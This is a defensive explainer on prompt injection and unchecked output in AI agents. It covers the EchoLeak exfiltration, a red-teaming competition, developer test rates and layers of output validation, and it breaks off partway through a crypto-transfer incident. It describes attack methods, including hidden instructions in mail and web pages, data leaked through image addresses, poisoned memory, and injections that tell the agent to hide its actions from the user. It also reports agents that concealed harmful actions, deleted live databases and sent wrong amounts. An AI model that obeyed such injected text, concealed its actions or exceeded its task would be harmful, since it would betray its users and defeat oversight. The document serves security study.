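# Prompt injection and missing output validation in AI agent incidents: how they cause harm, how they are detected, and how teams investigate them

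## What are prompt injection and output validation, and why do they matter for AI agents?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, carries them out through tools and reads the results. Its tools might search the web, query a database, run commands or send email. Prompt injection is text that the model follows as an instruction even though the text's author had no authority to give one. Output validation means checking the model's output, outside the model, before it reaches a screen, a tool or another program. They are related because an injection does harm only through the model's output.

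A Twitter user first used the term "prompt injection" in May 2022. That September, Willison (2022) independently proposed and popularized it in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. He used it to describe a trick that Riley Goodside had posted the day before, in which text submitted for translation overrode the instruction to translate it. In *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), Kai Greshake and colleagues added the indirect form, in which the text comes from a source that the application retrieves.

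A successful injection usually meant a bad answer in a simple chatbot, but security researcher Ariel Fogel told a conference that with agents it can set off a chain of real actions (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). Fogel contributes to the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes rankings of software risks. Its August 2026 list for language-model applications ranks prompt injection first for the third year running, although few recorded incidents involve it (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*). Improper output handling, OWASP's name for missing or weak output validation, ranks last of the ten (SC Media, *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*). This ranking understates its importance for agents, because the third entry, excessive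 agency, also concerns damaging actions that follow from manipulated output.

### How an agent works

In an invented example, a company's accounts department runs an assistant that can read emails from suppliers, look up invoices and send emails. A clerk asks it to work through the morning's messages.

The language model inside the assistant cannot open a mailbox. It takes in text and produces text. Ordinary code around it, known as scaffolding, does everything else. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, describe scaffolding as the code that structures the model's inputs and outputs and stands between the model, the user and the tools. The assistant works in a loop:

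1. The scaffolding assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives at one step. It combines the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the clerk's request and whatever the tools have returned so far.
2. The model writes an output. This may be an answer for the clerk, or it may be a tool call: a structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments, such as a recipient, a subject line and the body of a mail.
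3. The scaffolding reads the output. If it finds a tool call, it performs the operation, for instance by querying the invoice database or handing a message to the mail server.
4. The result, such as the text of an invoice or of the next mail, goes into the context, and the loop begins again. It ends when the model writes a final answer.

Developers can get a model to write tool calls by describing the tools in its instructions or by training it to use them. *Not what you've signed up for* cites Toolformer, a 2023 system whose model learned which tool to call, when to call it and which arguments to pass. With either method, the model picks an action by producing text based on the whole context. A supplier's email that the assistant opened early in the session normally stays in the context, so it can still influence a tool call several turns later.

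### Why nothing separates instructions from data

The parts of the accounts assistant's context come from people with very different standing.

| Part of the context | Who wrote it | May it give the assistant orders? |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | The developer | Yes |
| Request to work through the mail | The clerk | Yes, within the developer's limits |
| Text of a supplier's mail | Anyone who knows the address | No |
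| Invoice record | The accounts system, partly from suppliers' documents | No |

The right-hand column describes what the company intends, but nothing in the model enforces it. Software splits the whole context into tokens, pieces of text roughly a word long or shorter, and the model receives them as one sequence, from which it predicts the next token, then the one after. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C concludes that current models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt. Fogel likewise said in June 2026 that the model has no reliable way to separate the privileges of system prompts, user queries and retrieved content.

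Developers label the parts of a model's input and train models to give some labels priority over others. These measures help, but the labels are only more text for the model to interpret. Research that Willison describes found that models identify the source of text partly by its style, so a passage written like an instruction can override its label.

Security specialists often compare prompt injection with SQL injection, a weakness that web developers have known about for nearly thirty years. Programs use the SQL language to query databases. A carelessly written program builds a query by pasting in whatever a visitor types, such as a user name. If the visitor types a fragment of SQL instead, the database runs it as part of the command, and the visitor may be able to read or delete the whole database. Prompt injection is closely similar in this respect, because an application that pastes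 a stranger's email into a prompt also mixes data with instructions.

Unlike prompt injection, SQL injection can be reliably prevented with parameterised queries. The programmer writes the command with a placeholder and supplies the user name separately, so the database engine always treats the name as a value, never as a command, whatever characters it contains. In 2022, Willison hoped for an equivalent in language models, with one input for the instruction and another for the data. One OpenAI model of the time already accepted separate "instruction" and "input" fields, but attacks placed in the input field still worked. By April 2023, he thought such a separation would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build on the current design of language models.

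A defence that works 99% of the time still gives an attacker a reason to keep trying. Some practitioners argue that such a defence is worth having and that no security fix is perfect. Willison (2025) disputes the second claim, because parameterised queries protect completely against SQL injection when applied correctly, and a programmer who makes a mistake with them can restore that protection by fixing it. David C does not dismiss partial defences, since they lower the likelihood of a successful attack, but warns against any product that claims to stop prompt injection outright.

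David C prefers instead to compare prompt injection to a confused deputy, the security term for a program with high privileges that someone with low privileges tricks into using them on their behalf. The accounts assistant is allowed to read the supplier list but the sender of an email is not, so the sender gains by getting the assistant to act. Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable", so the sensible course is to limit what a confused model can do. If an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool.

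David C writes that SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, after websites had come to depend on databases without protecting them, and that it took a decade of breaches to bring better defaults. Companies are now building language models into most kinds of application, and similar breaches may follow if developers don't account for prompt injection when they design these applications.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

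In a direct prompt injection, the person using the application types the injected text. Users are allowed to ask the application for things, but not to replace the developer's instructions. In September 2022, a recruitment start-up released a Twitter bot that replied to any mention of remote work. Willison recorded that people soon got it to threaten the president and recite its own instructions.

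In an indirect prompt injection, the injected text sits in content that the agent reads, such as a web page, an email or a code repository, so the attacker needs no access to the agent. David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. One candidate has hidden a sentence in their CV telling the model to approve it, and the model does. The recruiter made an ordinary request and does not see the hidden sentence on the page.

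*Not what you've signed up for* distinguishes several ways such text can arrive. An attacker can publish it and wait for a search tool to retrieve it, or email it directly to an assistant that processes incoming messages. In the paper's experiments with Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, text on a web page could affect the model even when the person viewing the page could not see it. The paper also anticipated mail assistants that read a message containing instructions, look up personal data and send it out. The accounts assistant has the same combination of abilities.

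In a borderline case, a user copies text from an attacker's website and pastes it into a chat without knowing that it contains an instruction. The user enters the text, as in direct injection, but an outsider wrote it and the user is the victim. Who wrote the text matters more to an investigator than who entered it.

Jailbreaking differs from prompt injection, though people often use the names interchangeably, which Willison (2024) complained about. Under his definitions, reproduced in *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, jailbreaking attacks the safety filters built into the model itself. Prompt injection attacks an application built on the model and requires the application to combine trusted and untrusted text. For example, persuading a chatbot to explain how to make a drug is jailbreaking, while sending an email that causes the accounts assistant to send out a list of suppliers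 is prompt injection. The second attack may not involve a safety filter, because emailing a list is ordinary office work and a model trained to refuse dangerous requests has no particular reason to refuse it.

OWASP defines prompt injection more broadly, as any input, from a legitimate user or an attacker, that alters the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. That definition includes many jailbreaks, so different publishers may not be counting the same events when they report figures for "prompt injection".

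### Where output validation sits

Output validation checks what the model has written before the agent's scaffolding acts on it. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* describes the weakness that arises when an application passes model output to other components without enough checking. OWASP advises treating the model like any other user and validating what it sends to the systems behind it. A web developer would not run a command just because a visitor had typed it, and on this view a command from the model deserves no more trust. Text meant only for display also needs checking, because a browser may execute code in it.

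The right check depends on the action. Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Insecure output handling* recommends comparing outputs with the expected format and requiring a person's approval for high-risk actions such as sending external mail. A format check alone would achieve little for the accounts assistant, because an email that carries the supplier list to a stranger can have a valid address and a normal layout. Checking the recipient against the company's known contacts could block the email.

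The check has to run outside the model because injected text can manipulate anything inside the model's context. A system prompt that warns the model about injections is therefore not output validation. A second model that inspects the first one's output is outside that context, but it can be manipulated in the same way if it reads the injected text. Willison's 2022 post includes a case in which the suspect text also addressed the detector, which then reported that no injection had taken place. David C therefore emphasizes deterministic safeguards, meaning fixed rules in ordinary code, because their results don't depend on how persuasive the text is.

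Output validation has a use even when no attacker is involved, since a model can produce a harmful tool call by mistake.

### The three conditions for an incident

A prompt injection becomes an incident when outside text reaches the model, the model follows it, and no check stops the result. Removing any one of these conditions prevents the harm.

Some of these are easier to remove than others. The accounts assistant's job is to read mail from outsiders, so the company cannot close that route without giving up the assistant. Whether the model follows an injected instruction depends largely on its developer, and developers do not promise that it never will. When OpenAI launched its Atlas browser in October 2025, its security chief, Dane Stuckey, called prompt injection a "frontier, unsolved security problem" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Prompt injection*). The company has the most control over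 the check. OWASP's 2026 advice follows the same reasoning. It recommends assuming that someone will eventually get past the model's instruction boundary, and restricting what the model may do and what its outputs can reach.

Even when a check exists, it may not prevent harm. Fogel described attacks in which a list of pre-approved commands helped the attacker because it already included the commands the agent needed.

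Two well-known rules of thumb use similar lists of three properties to describe an agent's design before any incident. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally; an agent with all three is open to data theft. Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" widens the last item to include changing the state of a system, and says that an agent with all three properties should not run without supervision. An agent with fewer than three of the properties can still be unsafe. Willison pointed out that an agent that takes untrusted input and can change things can do damage without access to private data, and Fogel cited research in which attacks succeeded with only two of the properties present.

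The accounts assistant has all three. One morning it opens an email from outside the company and then sends the supplier list to an address that nobody in the department recognises. Outside text reached the model, and no check stopped the outgoing message. Nobody knows yet whether the email contained an instruction, or whether the model was following it. The model may have misunderstood what the clerk wanted.

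## How does injected text become a harmful action?

The accounts assistant has to read mail from strangers to do its job. Most agents also read from other sources, and outsiders can write to nearly all of those sources.

### How outside text reaches an agent

| Channel | Who can write to it | Why the agent reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | Site owners, advertisers, people who post reviews or comments | To search, compare or summarise |
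| Mail and calendar entries | Anyone who knows the address | To summarise, reply or schedule |
| Shared documents | Anyone with editing rights, and the authors of any text pasted in | To answer questions about the contents |
| Code repositories and issue trackers | Contributors and, on many public projects, anyone with an account | To fix bugs and review changes |
| Tool descriptions | Whoever publishes or maintains the tool | To learn which tools exist and how to call them |
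| Stored memory | The agent itself, drawing on whatever it has read | To carry facts and preferences into later sessions |

People put instructions for models in web pages for defence as well as attack. Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, found some that protect a site's content or detect automated visitors, and others that disrupt models or manipulate reputations. Most were in parts of the page that a browser does not display. Some hidden text is clearly criminal. For example, the security company Zscaler found sites that tried to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*.

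Calendar invitations can reach an agent as easily as email, because many calendars display an invitation before the recipient accepts it. Even when someone has chosen who can edit a shared document, its text may come from outsiders, such as a contractor's report or a form that customers fill in.

Coding agents read parts of a repository that people tend to skim. For a public competition, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues placed injections in code comments, configuration files and descriptions of proposed changes, all of which an attacker could plausibly control (*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, 2026).

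Tool descriptions are easy to overlook because users rarely see them, but the scaffolding puts them in the model's context before work begins. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets an outside publisher supply both a tool and its description. Lateos' *GPT-5 Nano Vulnerability test results you should know before deploying* (2026) reports that this small OpenAI model resisted simple attacks but was susceptible to poisoned MCP descriptions. The test had only ten cases for each type of attack, too few to give a reliable rate.

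### How one injection affects later sessions

Injected text normally leaves the context when the session ends. It can outlast the session if the agent first writes something down.

Many agents keep notes about a user's preferences and past decisions, and the scaffolding loads these notes into later sessions. Suppose a supplier's email gets an accounts assistant to save a false note about where to send payment queries. In later sessions, the note appears in the context as something the assistant recorded itself, with no sign that it came from an email. Deleting the email does not remove the note. The harmful action may follow weeks later, in a session where the assistant reads no outside mail.

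An injection can also persist through configuration files. Coding agents commonly read a file of project instructions when they start work in a repository, and a settings file may determine which commands they can run without approval. If an injection gets the agent to change either file, the change affects later sessions and can spread to colleagues who download the updated repository. Version control lets people review changes to these files, but often nobody reviews changes to an agent's memory.

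False information can persist even within one conversation. In *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), a study of browsers with built-in agents, the security firm Trail of Bits warns that an injection can plant false information in the chat history without the user noticing. The model may then rely on it in later answers. In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) lists poisoned memory among four attacks that separate research teams published within about ten days in July 2026.

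### Why the model follows the text

An agent is supposed to act on what it reads. If a supplier emails a clerk's agent to ask for a copy of an invoice, the clerk may want the agent to send one. An injected instruction can look much like that request, and the model has to work out from the text alone whether the clerk would approve.

The harmful action can look routine too. In one of the competition's scenarios, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A marketing email contains instructions to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Mail assistants often mark messages as read, but here the user would miss the deadline.

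Training models to give some sources priority over others works better against direct attacks than indirect ones. In OpenAI's August 2026 tests, about 0.05% of direct attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 3.77% of indirect ones, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. The gap remained in GPT-6 Sol, which OpenAI reported in October had resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). One likely reason is that a model can reject a user's attempt to override its rules without losing anything useful, but it needs tool results to do its work. The two kinds of test also used different attacks, so the source of the text may not explain the whole gap.

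Injected text is more likely to work if it resembles something with more authority. The competition's most successful strategy imitated the model's own reasoning and worked in 4.3% of attempts. Most of the models had their reasoning mode switched off, so the result may not hold when it is on. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks presented the conversation as a simulation with its own controls, and together they succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models.

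Clues about where text came from make models less likely to follow injected instructions. Khodayari and colleagues found that models complied less often when given a web page with its structure intact than when given the same page as plain text.

### Why some combinations of tools are dangerous

Trail of Bits explains how each ability in Willison's "lethal trifecta" increases the danger of a browser agent. With injection alone, an attacker can plant false information in the chat. If the agent can also send data out, the attacker can obtain the chat history, which may be sensitive. If the agent also has tools that retrieve the user's private data, the attacker can steal that data.

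An agent with web access may be able to leak data even if it cannot send email or other messages. Opening a web page sends a request to a server, which the attacker may own.

Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes a test in which the agent has all three abilities. Google gives the agent an invented conversation in which the user has mentioned private information, such as a passport number. The user then asks for a summary of the latest email, which the attacker wrote. The attack succeeds if the agent emails the private information to the attacker rather than only summarising the message. The attacker does not know what the conversation contains, so the same email has to work on many conversations.

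Manifold Security found that any other browser extension could make Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar, because the assistant did not check whether a click was genuine (Constantin). The attack used a forged click rather than injected text, but an injection in an assistant with the same access could target the same private data. Manifold rated the flaw as high severity, or critical if the user had let the assistant act without asking.

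### How often models comply

The competition offers the most detailed evidence. Gray Swan AI, a security company, ran it over three weeks with AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, whose models were among the 13 tested, co-wrote the paper. Participants did not see the models' names, which reduced the risk that they would choose targets by reputation.

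Each scenario began partway through a conversation between a user and an agent. Participants could insert text in one place, such as the body of an email, and knew which harmful action they had to cause. The agent then had one turn, in which it could make several tool calls. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if a program confirmed the harmful action and a language model judged that the agent's final answer gave no sign of it.

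The 464 participants made 271,588 distinct attempts, and 8,648 (about 3.2%) succeeded. The success rate by model ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants found a successful attack on Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main results, and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

Requiring the attack to be hidden lowers these figures. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its final answer passed the concealment test in roughly half of those cases. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 carried out the action in 1% to 3% of attempts. A user who reads only the final answer would miss many of these actions. The agent's log of tool calls would show them, but Dziemian and colleagues consider such logs too long and complex for most users to check.

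Agents that called text-based tools were the most vulnerable, with an attack success rate of 4.82%, followed by agents operating a graphical interface (3.13%) and coding agents (2.51%). More capable models were not reliably safer. The correlation between attack success rates and scores on a hard science test was weak and not statistically significant, and a model's developer mattered more than its capability.

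Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because real attackers rarely see the user's conversation or know exactly which tools are available. This is reasonable for an average attacker, but a skilled attacker with the same information could do better than the average. The averages include many attempts by inexperienced participants, and a few skilled people disproportionately influenced the results. The competition also did not test attackers who adapt over several turns with the agent.

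Khodayari and colleagues studied web content in 5,200 controlled experiments with 13 models and four ways of representing a page, an average of 100 runs per combination. Compliance reached 8% for smaller models that received plain text. This is close to the highest rate in the competition, but the two studies used different models and attacks, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

### What developers report

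Developers publish their own injection results in system cards, which describe a model's tests and known risks. Several of the table's figures for Anthropic's models come from accounts of these cards by the news sites VentureBeat and The Decoder and the consultancy Digital Applied (2026), and from *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview. Here, "safeguards" means protections added around the model.

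| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, 200 attempts, no safeguards | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, one attempt, no safeguards | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, by the 200th attempt, no safeguards | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, by the 200th attempt, with safeguards | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
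| Claude Opus 4.6 | Browser, without and with safeguards | 80.41% and 7.43% | *Prompt Injection Robustness* |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Browser, without and with safeguards | 0.68% and 0% | *Prompt Injection Robustness* |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 0.41% | Digital Applied |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test, after 15 attempts | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser, 129 scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |
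| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect tests | 2.87% | Cross |

Anthropic's models became considerably more resistant to prompt injection during 2026. In July, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported gains across coding, computer use and browsing. In September, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 called that model the company's most robust yet on an external test of indirect injection. Later that month, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test it included.

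Figures from different cards are hard to compare. Opus 4.6 scored 0% in coding, yet Digital Applied gives 2.09% for the later Opus 4.8. The tests may have changed between the two cards, so the higher figure may not mean that the newer model is weaker.

### Why the rates differ so much

How often injected text succeeds in a test depends heavily on whether the attacks are fixed or adaptive. A fixed test uses the same texts on every model, which makes it easy to repeat, but developers can train their models to resist those texts or similar ones. An adaptive attacker changes the text after seeing how the model responds. Dziemian and colleagues cite earlier work in which adaptive attacks easily got past defences with a reported attack success rate of 0%.

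Google uses automated attackers that repeatedly rewrite an email and keep the versions that work better. It wants these attacks to be as strong as possible, because a model's resistance to weak ones reveals little. Some attackers use the model's estimate of how likely an attack is to succeed, which an outsider would not normally have. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) also uses an adaptive method in its study of 14 models.

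A test built from attacks on weak models can also make a strong model look safer than it is. When Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 attacks that had succeeded against at least one model, the success rates rose to between 2.5% and 53%. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded against the others 44% to 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus 4.5.

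Repeated attempts make an attack much more likely to succeed. Models do not always respond to the same text in the same way, and some attacks in the competition failed when the researchers repeated them on the model they had originally beaten. An attacker can exploit this variation by sending many emails. Against Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface, the success rate rose from 17.8% after one attempt to 78.6% after 200. If each attempt had had an independent 17.8% chance, the rate would have passed 85% after ten. The slower rise suggests that some scenarios were much harder to attack than others, so an average can hide a few scenarios where an attacker nearly always succeeds.

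Some tests measure the model alone, while others measure the full product, including its safeguards. Safeguards reduced the success rate of browser attacks on Opus 4.6 from 80.41% to 7.43%, but in a graphical interface they only reduced the success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. A company that builds its own agent on the same model may not get the safeguards in the developer's product, so the rate without them may be more relevant.

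Zero successful attacks in a test does not mean that a model is immune. If the 129 browser scenarios for Opus 5 were independent trials, zero successes would still be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, and that limit would apply only to attacks like those in the test. A model can also resist the attacks in one benchmark but not those in another. PromptArmor, a security company that sells protection against such attacks, says its *FrontierBreach* benchmark is the only one it knows of with successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The benchmark uses long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades.

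None of these percentages is the probability that a company will be breached, as TechRepublic points out about OpenAI's figures. That probability also depends on how often attackers try, what the agent can access, and whether anything checks a tool call before it runs.

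## How does unchecked output cause harm, with or without an attacker?

OWASP's 2025 list separates prompt injection (LLM01), which concerns the text that enters a model, from what an application does with the model's output. Missing output validation falls under the latter, which OWASP calls improper output handling (LLM05). An agent that runs every command its model writes can wipe a disk even if it never receives text from an outsider.

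When prompt injection combines with missing output validation, the agent becomes a confused deputy. If the accounts assistant turns a supplier's email into a database query that nobody checks, the sender gains some of the assistant's access to the invoice database.

Published work lists improper output handling under several numbers, including LLM02 in 2023, when it was called "insecure output handling", and LLM10 since August 2026. Invicti, a security-testing company, reports in its post *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) that OWASP widened the entry while lowering its rank. The entry now covers command-line windows that obey control codes in the text they display, and applications that automatically load images or other resources named in a model's output. Invicti attributes the lower rank to more urgent risks elsewhere on the list, not to a reduced danger from this one.

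### What different kinds of output can do

| Output | What happens to it | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Text with links, images or script | An application displays it | Private data leaks, or script runs in the reader's browser |
| Database query | A database executes it | Records disappear or reach the wrong person |
| Program code or shell command | A computer runs it | An attacker gains control, or a mistake destroys a system |
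| Tool-call arguments | A tool uses the recipient, path or amount | Mail, files or money go to the wrong place |
| Structured data | Another program loads it | The other program changes its behaviour |
| Package name | A developer or agent installs the package | Malware enters the project |

Displaying an image can leak data, just as opening a web page can, because the application requests the image from a server and the image's address can contain private information. Microsoft (2025) describes such a leak, which the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported to the company and which it then blocked with fixed rules. A link can leak data in the same way if the reader clicks it.

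Database queries can do damage at the user's own request. In one of OWASP's scenarios, a user asks a chat feature for a query that deletes every table, and the database runs the result. OWASP recommends parameterised queries for any database operation that involves model output, but these don't prevent the deletion when the model writes the whole command. A read-only database account would prevent it.

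Shell commands may let an attacker run code on someone else's computer. Cohesity, a data-security company, cites a flaw in the coding assistant GitHub Copilot that allowed this, listed as CVE-2025-53773 in CVE, a public catalogue of software flaws. Cohesity calls it a confirmed production exploit, but uses the same label for EchoLeak, which no one is known to have used in a real attack. The label therefore seems to mean only that an exploit works on a released product.

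A harmful tool call can look normal to other security systems. In an example from Microsoft, an injection causes an agent to send phishing links to the user's colleagues. The messages pass the usual checks for forged senders because they come from the user's account.

Structured data can be valid and still carry an unwanted instruction. In another OWASP scenario, a general-purpose model passes its response directly to an extension with administrative functions, and the extension shuts down for maintenance. Similarly, if a program builds a file path from unchecked model output, the path may lead outside the intended folder.

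Models also sometimes recommend software packages that don't exist. An attacker can publish malware under the made-up name and wait for someone to install it. OWASP cites a press report of developers downloading packages that AI had invented. Checking that a package exists catches the model's mistake only until an attacker registers the name.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their emails and files. Researchers at Aim Security built a working demonstration in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft. The paper *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from public information. Copilot could not send emails by itself, so the attack extracted data through the display of its answers.

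The attack began with an ordinary-looking email to an employee. Its instructions resembled a request to a human reader, and Microsoft's injection detector missed them. When the employee later asked Copilot a question about internal matters, Copilot retrieved the email together with company documents. It then followed the email's instructions and placed confidential details in the web address of an image in its answer.

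Two controls on the output should have stopped the leak. Copilot removed external links from its answers, but its filter recognised only one way of writing them. The application also restricted images to approved domains, but one approved Microsoft service could fetch content from other addresses. When the answer appeared, the application requested the image through that service, and the request carried the data to the attacker's server.

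The employee did not have to click anything and would have seen at most a broken image. The email also contained an instruction to leave it out of the answer, so the employee had no sign that an outsider had influenced Copilot.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and disclosed it on June 11. Customers did not have to act, and Microsoft had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against them. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection leading to actual data theft from a production AI system. However, it was a demonstration, and Willison (2025) considered it an extended variant of leaks already seen in a dozen products.

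Reddy and Gujral assign the hidden instructions to OWASP's prompt injection category, and the link and the approved service to insecure output handling. They also classify retrieving an outsider's email for an internal question as excessive agency. The official classification is less specific. *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists the flaw as command injection. The current record, reproduced by the vulnerability database GCVE (2025), uses a broader class, failure to neutralise special elements in output that another component uses. That output can come from any software, so the change does not mean that Microsoft considers the missing output check the main cause.

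The severity scores also differ. Microsoft gave the flaw 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 (high). Unlike the database's score, Microsoft's is based on the assumptions that the damage could spread beyond the vulnerable component and that an attacker could alter some data.

Later experiments show how much such leaks depend on what the interface displays. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt reported agent incidents offline and ran current models on them. Eleven rebuilt cases initially produced no harm because the reports had left out a detail of the product. In four injection cases, the missing detail was that the interface displayed images from the agent's reply. Eight of the eleven produced harm once the rebuilds included those details. In the EchoLeak rebuild, which never produced harm, Claude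 Haiku 4.5 labeled the injected request an attack and refused it, but Copilot's own model and filters may have behaved differently.

### Five levels of validation

A company can check an agent's output at five levels. Suppose an attacker takes over a known supplier's mailbox and uses it to email the company's AI accounts assistant. A clerk has asked the assistant to work through the morning's messages, and it drafts a reply with the full supplier list attached.

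| Level | What it establishes | Result for the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Format | The tool call is complete and correctly written | Passes: the address, subject and body are all valid |
| Permitted values | Every argument is within fixed limits | Passes: the recipient is a known supplier |
| Agreement with the request | The action serves what the user asked for | Fails: the clerk did not ask to send anyone the supplier list |
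| Provenance | Each argument came from a suitable source | Fails: internal data would go to an address taken from incoming mail |
| Human confirmation | A person accepts this particular action | Depends on whether the clerk notices the attachment |

**Format.** The scaffolding normally has to check the format because a tool cannot run an incomplete call. Restricting answers to a few simple elements also makes them safer to display, since the application can drop images and script. Reddy and Gujral suggest flagging unusually long answers to short questions and random-looking strings that may hide encoded data. Neither check would flag the reply to the supplier, which is a normal length and contains no such strings.

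Checks on permitted values include lists of approved recipients, spending limits and folders that the agent may not leave. An attacker can exploit whatever the rules permit, as with the pre-approved commands that Fogel described. In EchoLeak, the loophole was an approved service, so teams that approve domains also have to check where those domains forward requests.

Reddy and Gujral expect that strict limits on where requests can go would stop leaks like EchoLeak, but that restricting the format of answers would miss the automatic image request. Their comparison is theoretical, and they ran no experiments.

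Checking whether an action agrees with the user's request is harder because people make requests in ordinary language and leave much unsaid. For example, "Work through the morning's messages" could include sending a supplier a copy of its own invoice. A second model could compare each action with the request, as long as it does not read the supplier's email.

The company could instead set limits for the task before the assistant opens any mail. It might let the assistant look up invoices and reply to their senders, but not attach records about other suppliers. Such limits are more reliable than a second model's judgement, but someone has to write them for each kind of task, and they will sometimes block work that the clerk wanted done.

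A rule against using addresses from incoming mail would prevent the assistant from replying to anyone, so the rule has to consider the sources of both the address and the content. The assistant can use an outsider's address to reply about that outsider's invoice, but not to send a list drawn from internal records.

The scaffolding can apply this rule without deciding whether the email contains an injection. The rule is harder to apply when the model summarises several documents, because the summary no longer shows which words came from which source. A cautious system then has to apply every source's restrictions to the whole summary. FIDES, a research system from Microsoft, tracks how information flows through an agent.

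Copilot in Outlook can draft an email, but the user has to approve the text and send it. Microsoft considers this kind of human confirmation very effective against leaks and unintended actions, though inconvenient. It works only if the user sees what the action will do. A clerk who sees only "Reply to supplier?" may approve the message without knowing about the attachment. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, no session with confirmation caused harm. However, their simulated user approved only actions that the task had asked for, and a busy clerk may be less careful.

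Even a complete set of checks on a tool call's arguments can miss a leak. Microsoft points out that if an attacker can observe whether an agent has called a tool, the call itself can reveal one bit of information. A pattern of calls can therefore leak information even when each call is harmless and correctly addressed.

### Accidents without an attacker

The accounts assistant could also send the supplier list to a stranger by mistake, for instance by confusing two contacts with similar names. The tool call and the harm would be the same as in an attack. A tool receives only the call and its arguments, so without a check it carries out the call whether it is mistaken or malicious.

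Wang and colleagues found 72 publicly reported agent incidents that caused harm outside tests and demonstrations, and 62 of them had no attacker. The most common cause, with 23 incidents, was acting on the wrong target, such as the wrong database, path, recipient, amount or unit. Language models assigned these causes. When another model relabelled the incidents without seeing the first labels, it assigned the same cause in 55 of the 72, so the exact count for each cause is uncertain.

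#### The wrong database

A coding agent often runs a project's tests to check its own work. The tests may create and delete records in whichever database a configuration file names. If the file names the live database, running the tests deletes real records. The command passes the first three levels because it is correctly written, it is on the list of approved commands, and the user wanted the code tested. A provenance check for outsiders' text doesn't flag it either, because the database's address came from the company's own file.

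Wang and colleagues used a shared database of this kind to reconstruct how Replit's coding agent deleted a company's production data. They recommend keeping the passwords for live systems in an account that the agent cannot use. This amounts to a strict limit on permitted values, because the agent cannot reach the live database whatever the model writes.

Agents may also fail to react to a visible warning sign. Wang and colleagues had a language model read the transcripts of 164 harmful sessions. In 64 of them, the agent had already received a tool result that showed the hazard. In all 164, the agent acted without first naming the hazard in its own text, so a check that relies on the agent to report its own doubts would not have stopped any of these actions.

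#### The wrong amount

In February 2026, a social media user asked Lobstar Wilde, a trading agent with its own cryptocurrency wallet, for money. The intended gift was about 52,439 of its tokens, worth roughly $310, but the agent sent 52.4 million, a thousand times as many. OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) puts the loss at $441,000. The tokens would have been hard to sell at that price, and BlockEden.xyz's *The Lobstar Wilde Incident* (2026) estimates they brought in about $40,000.

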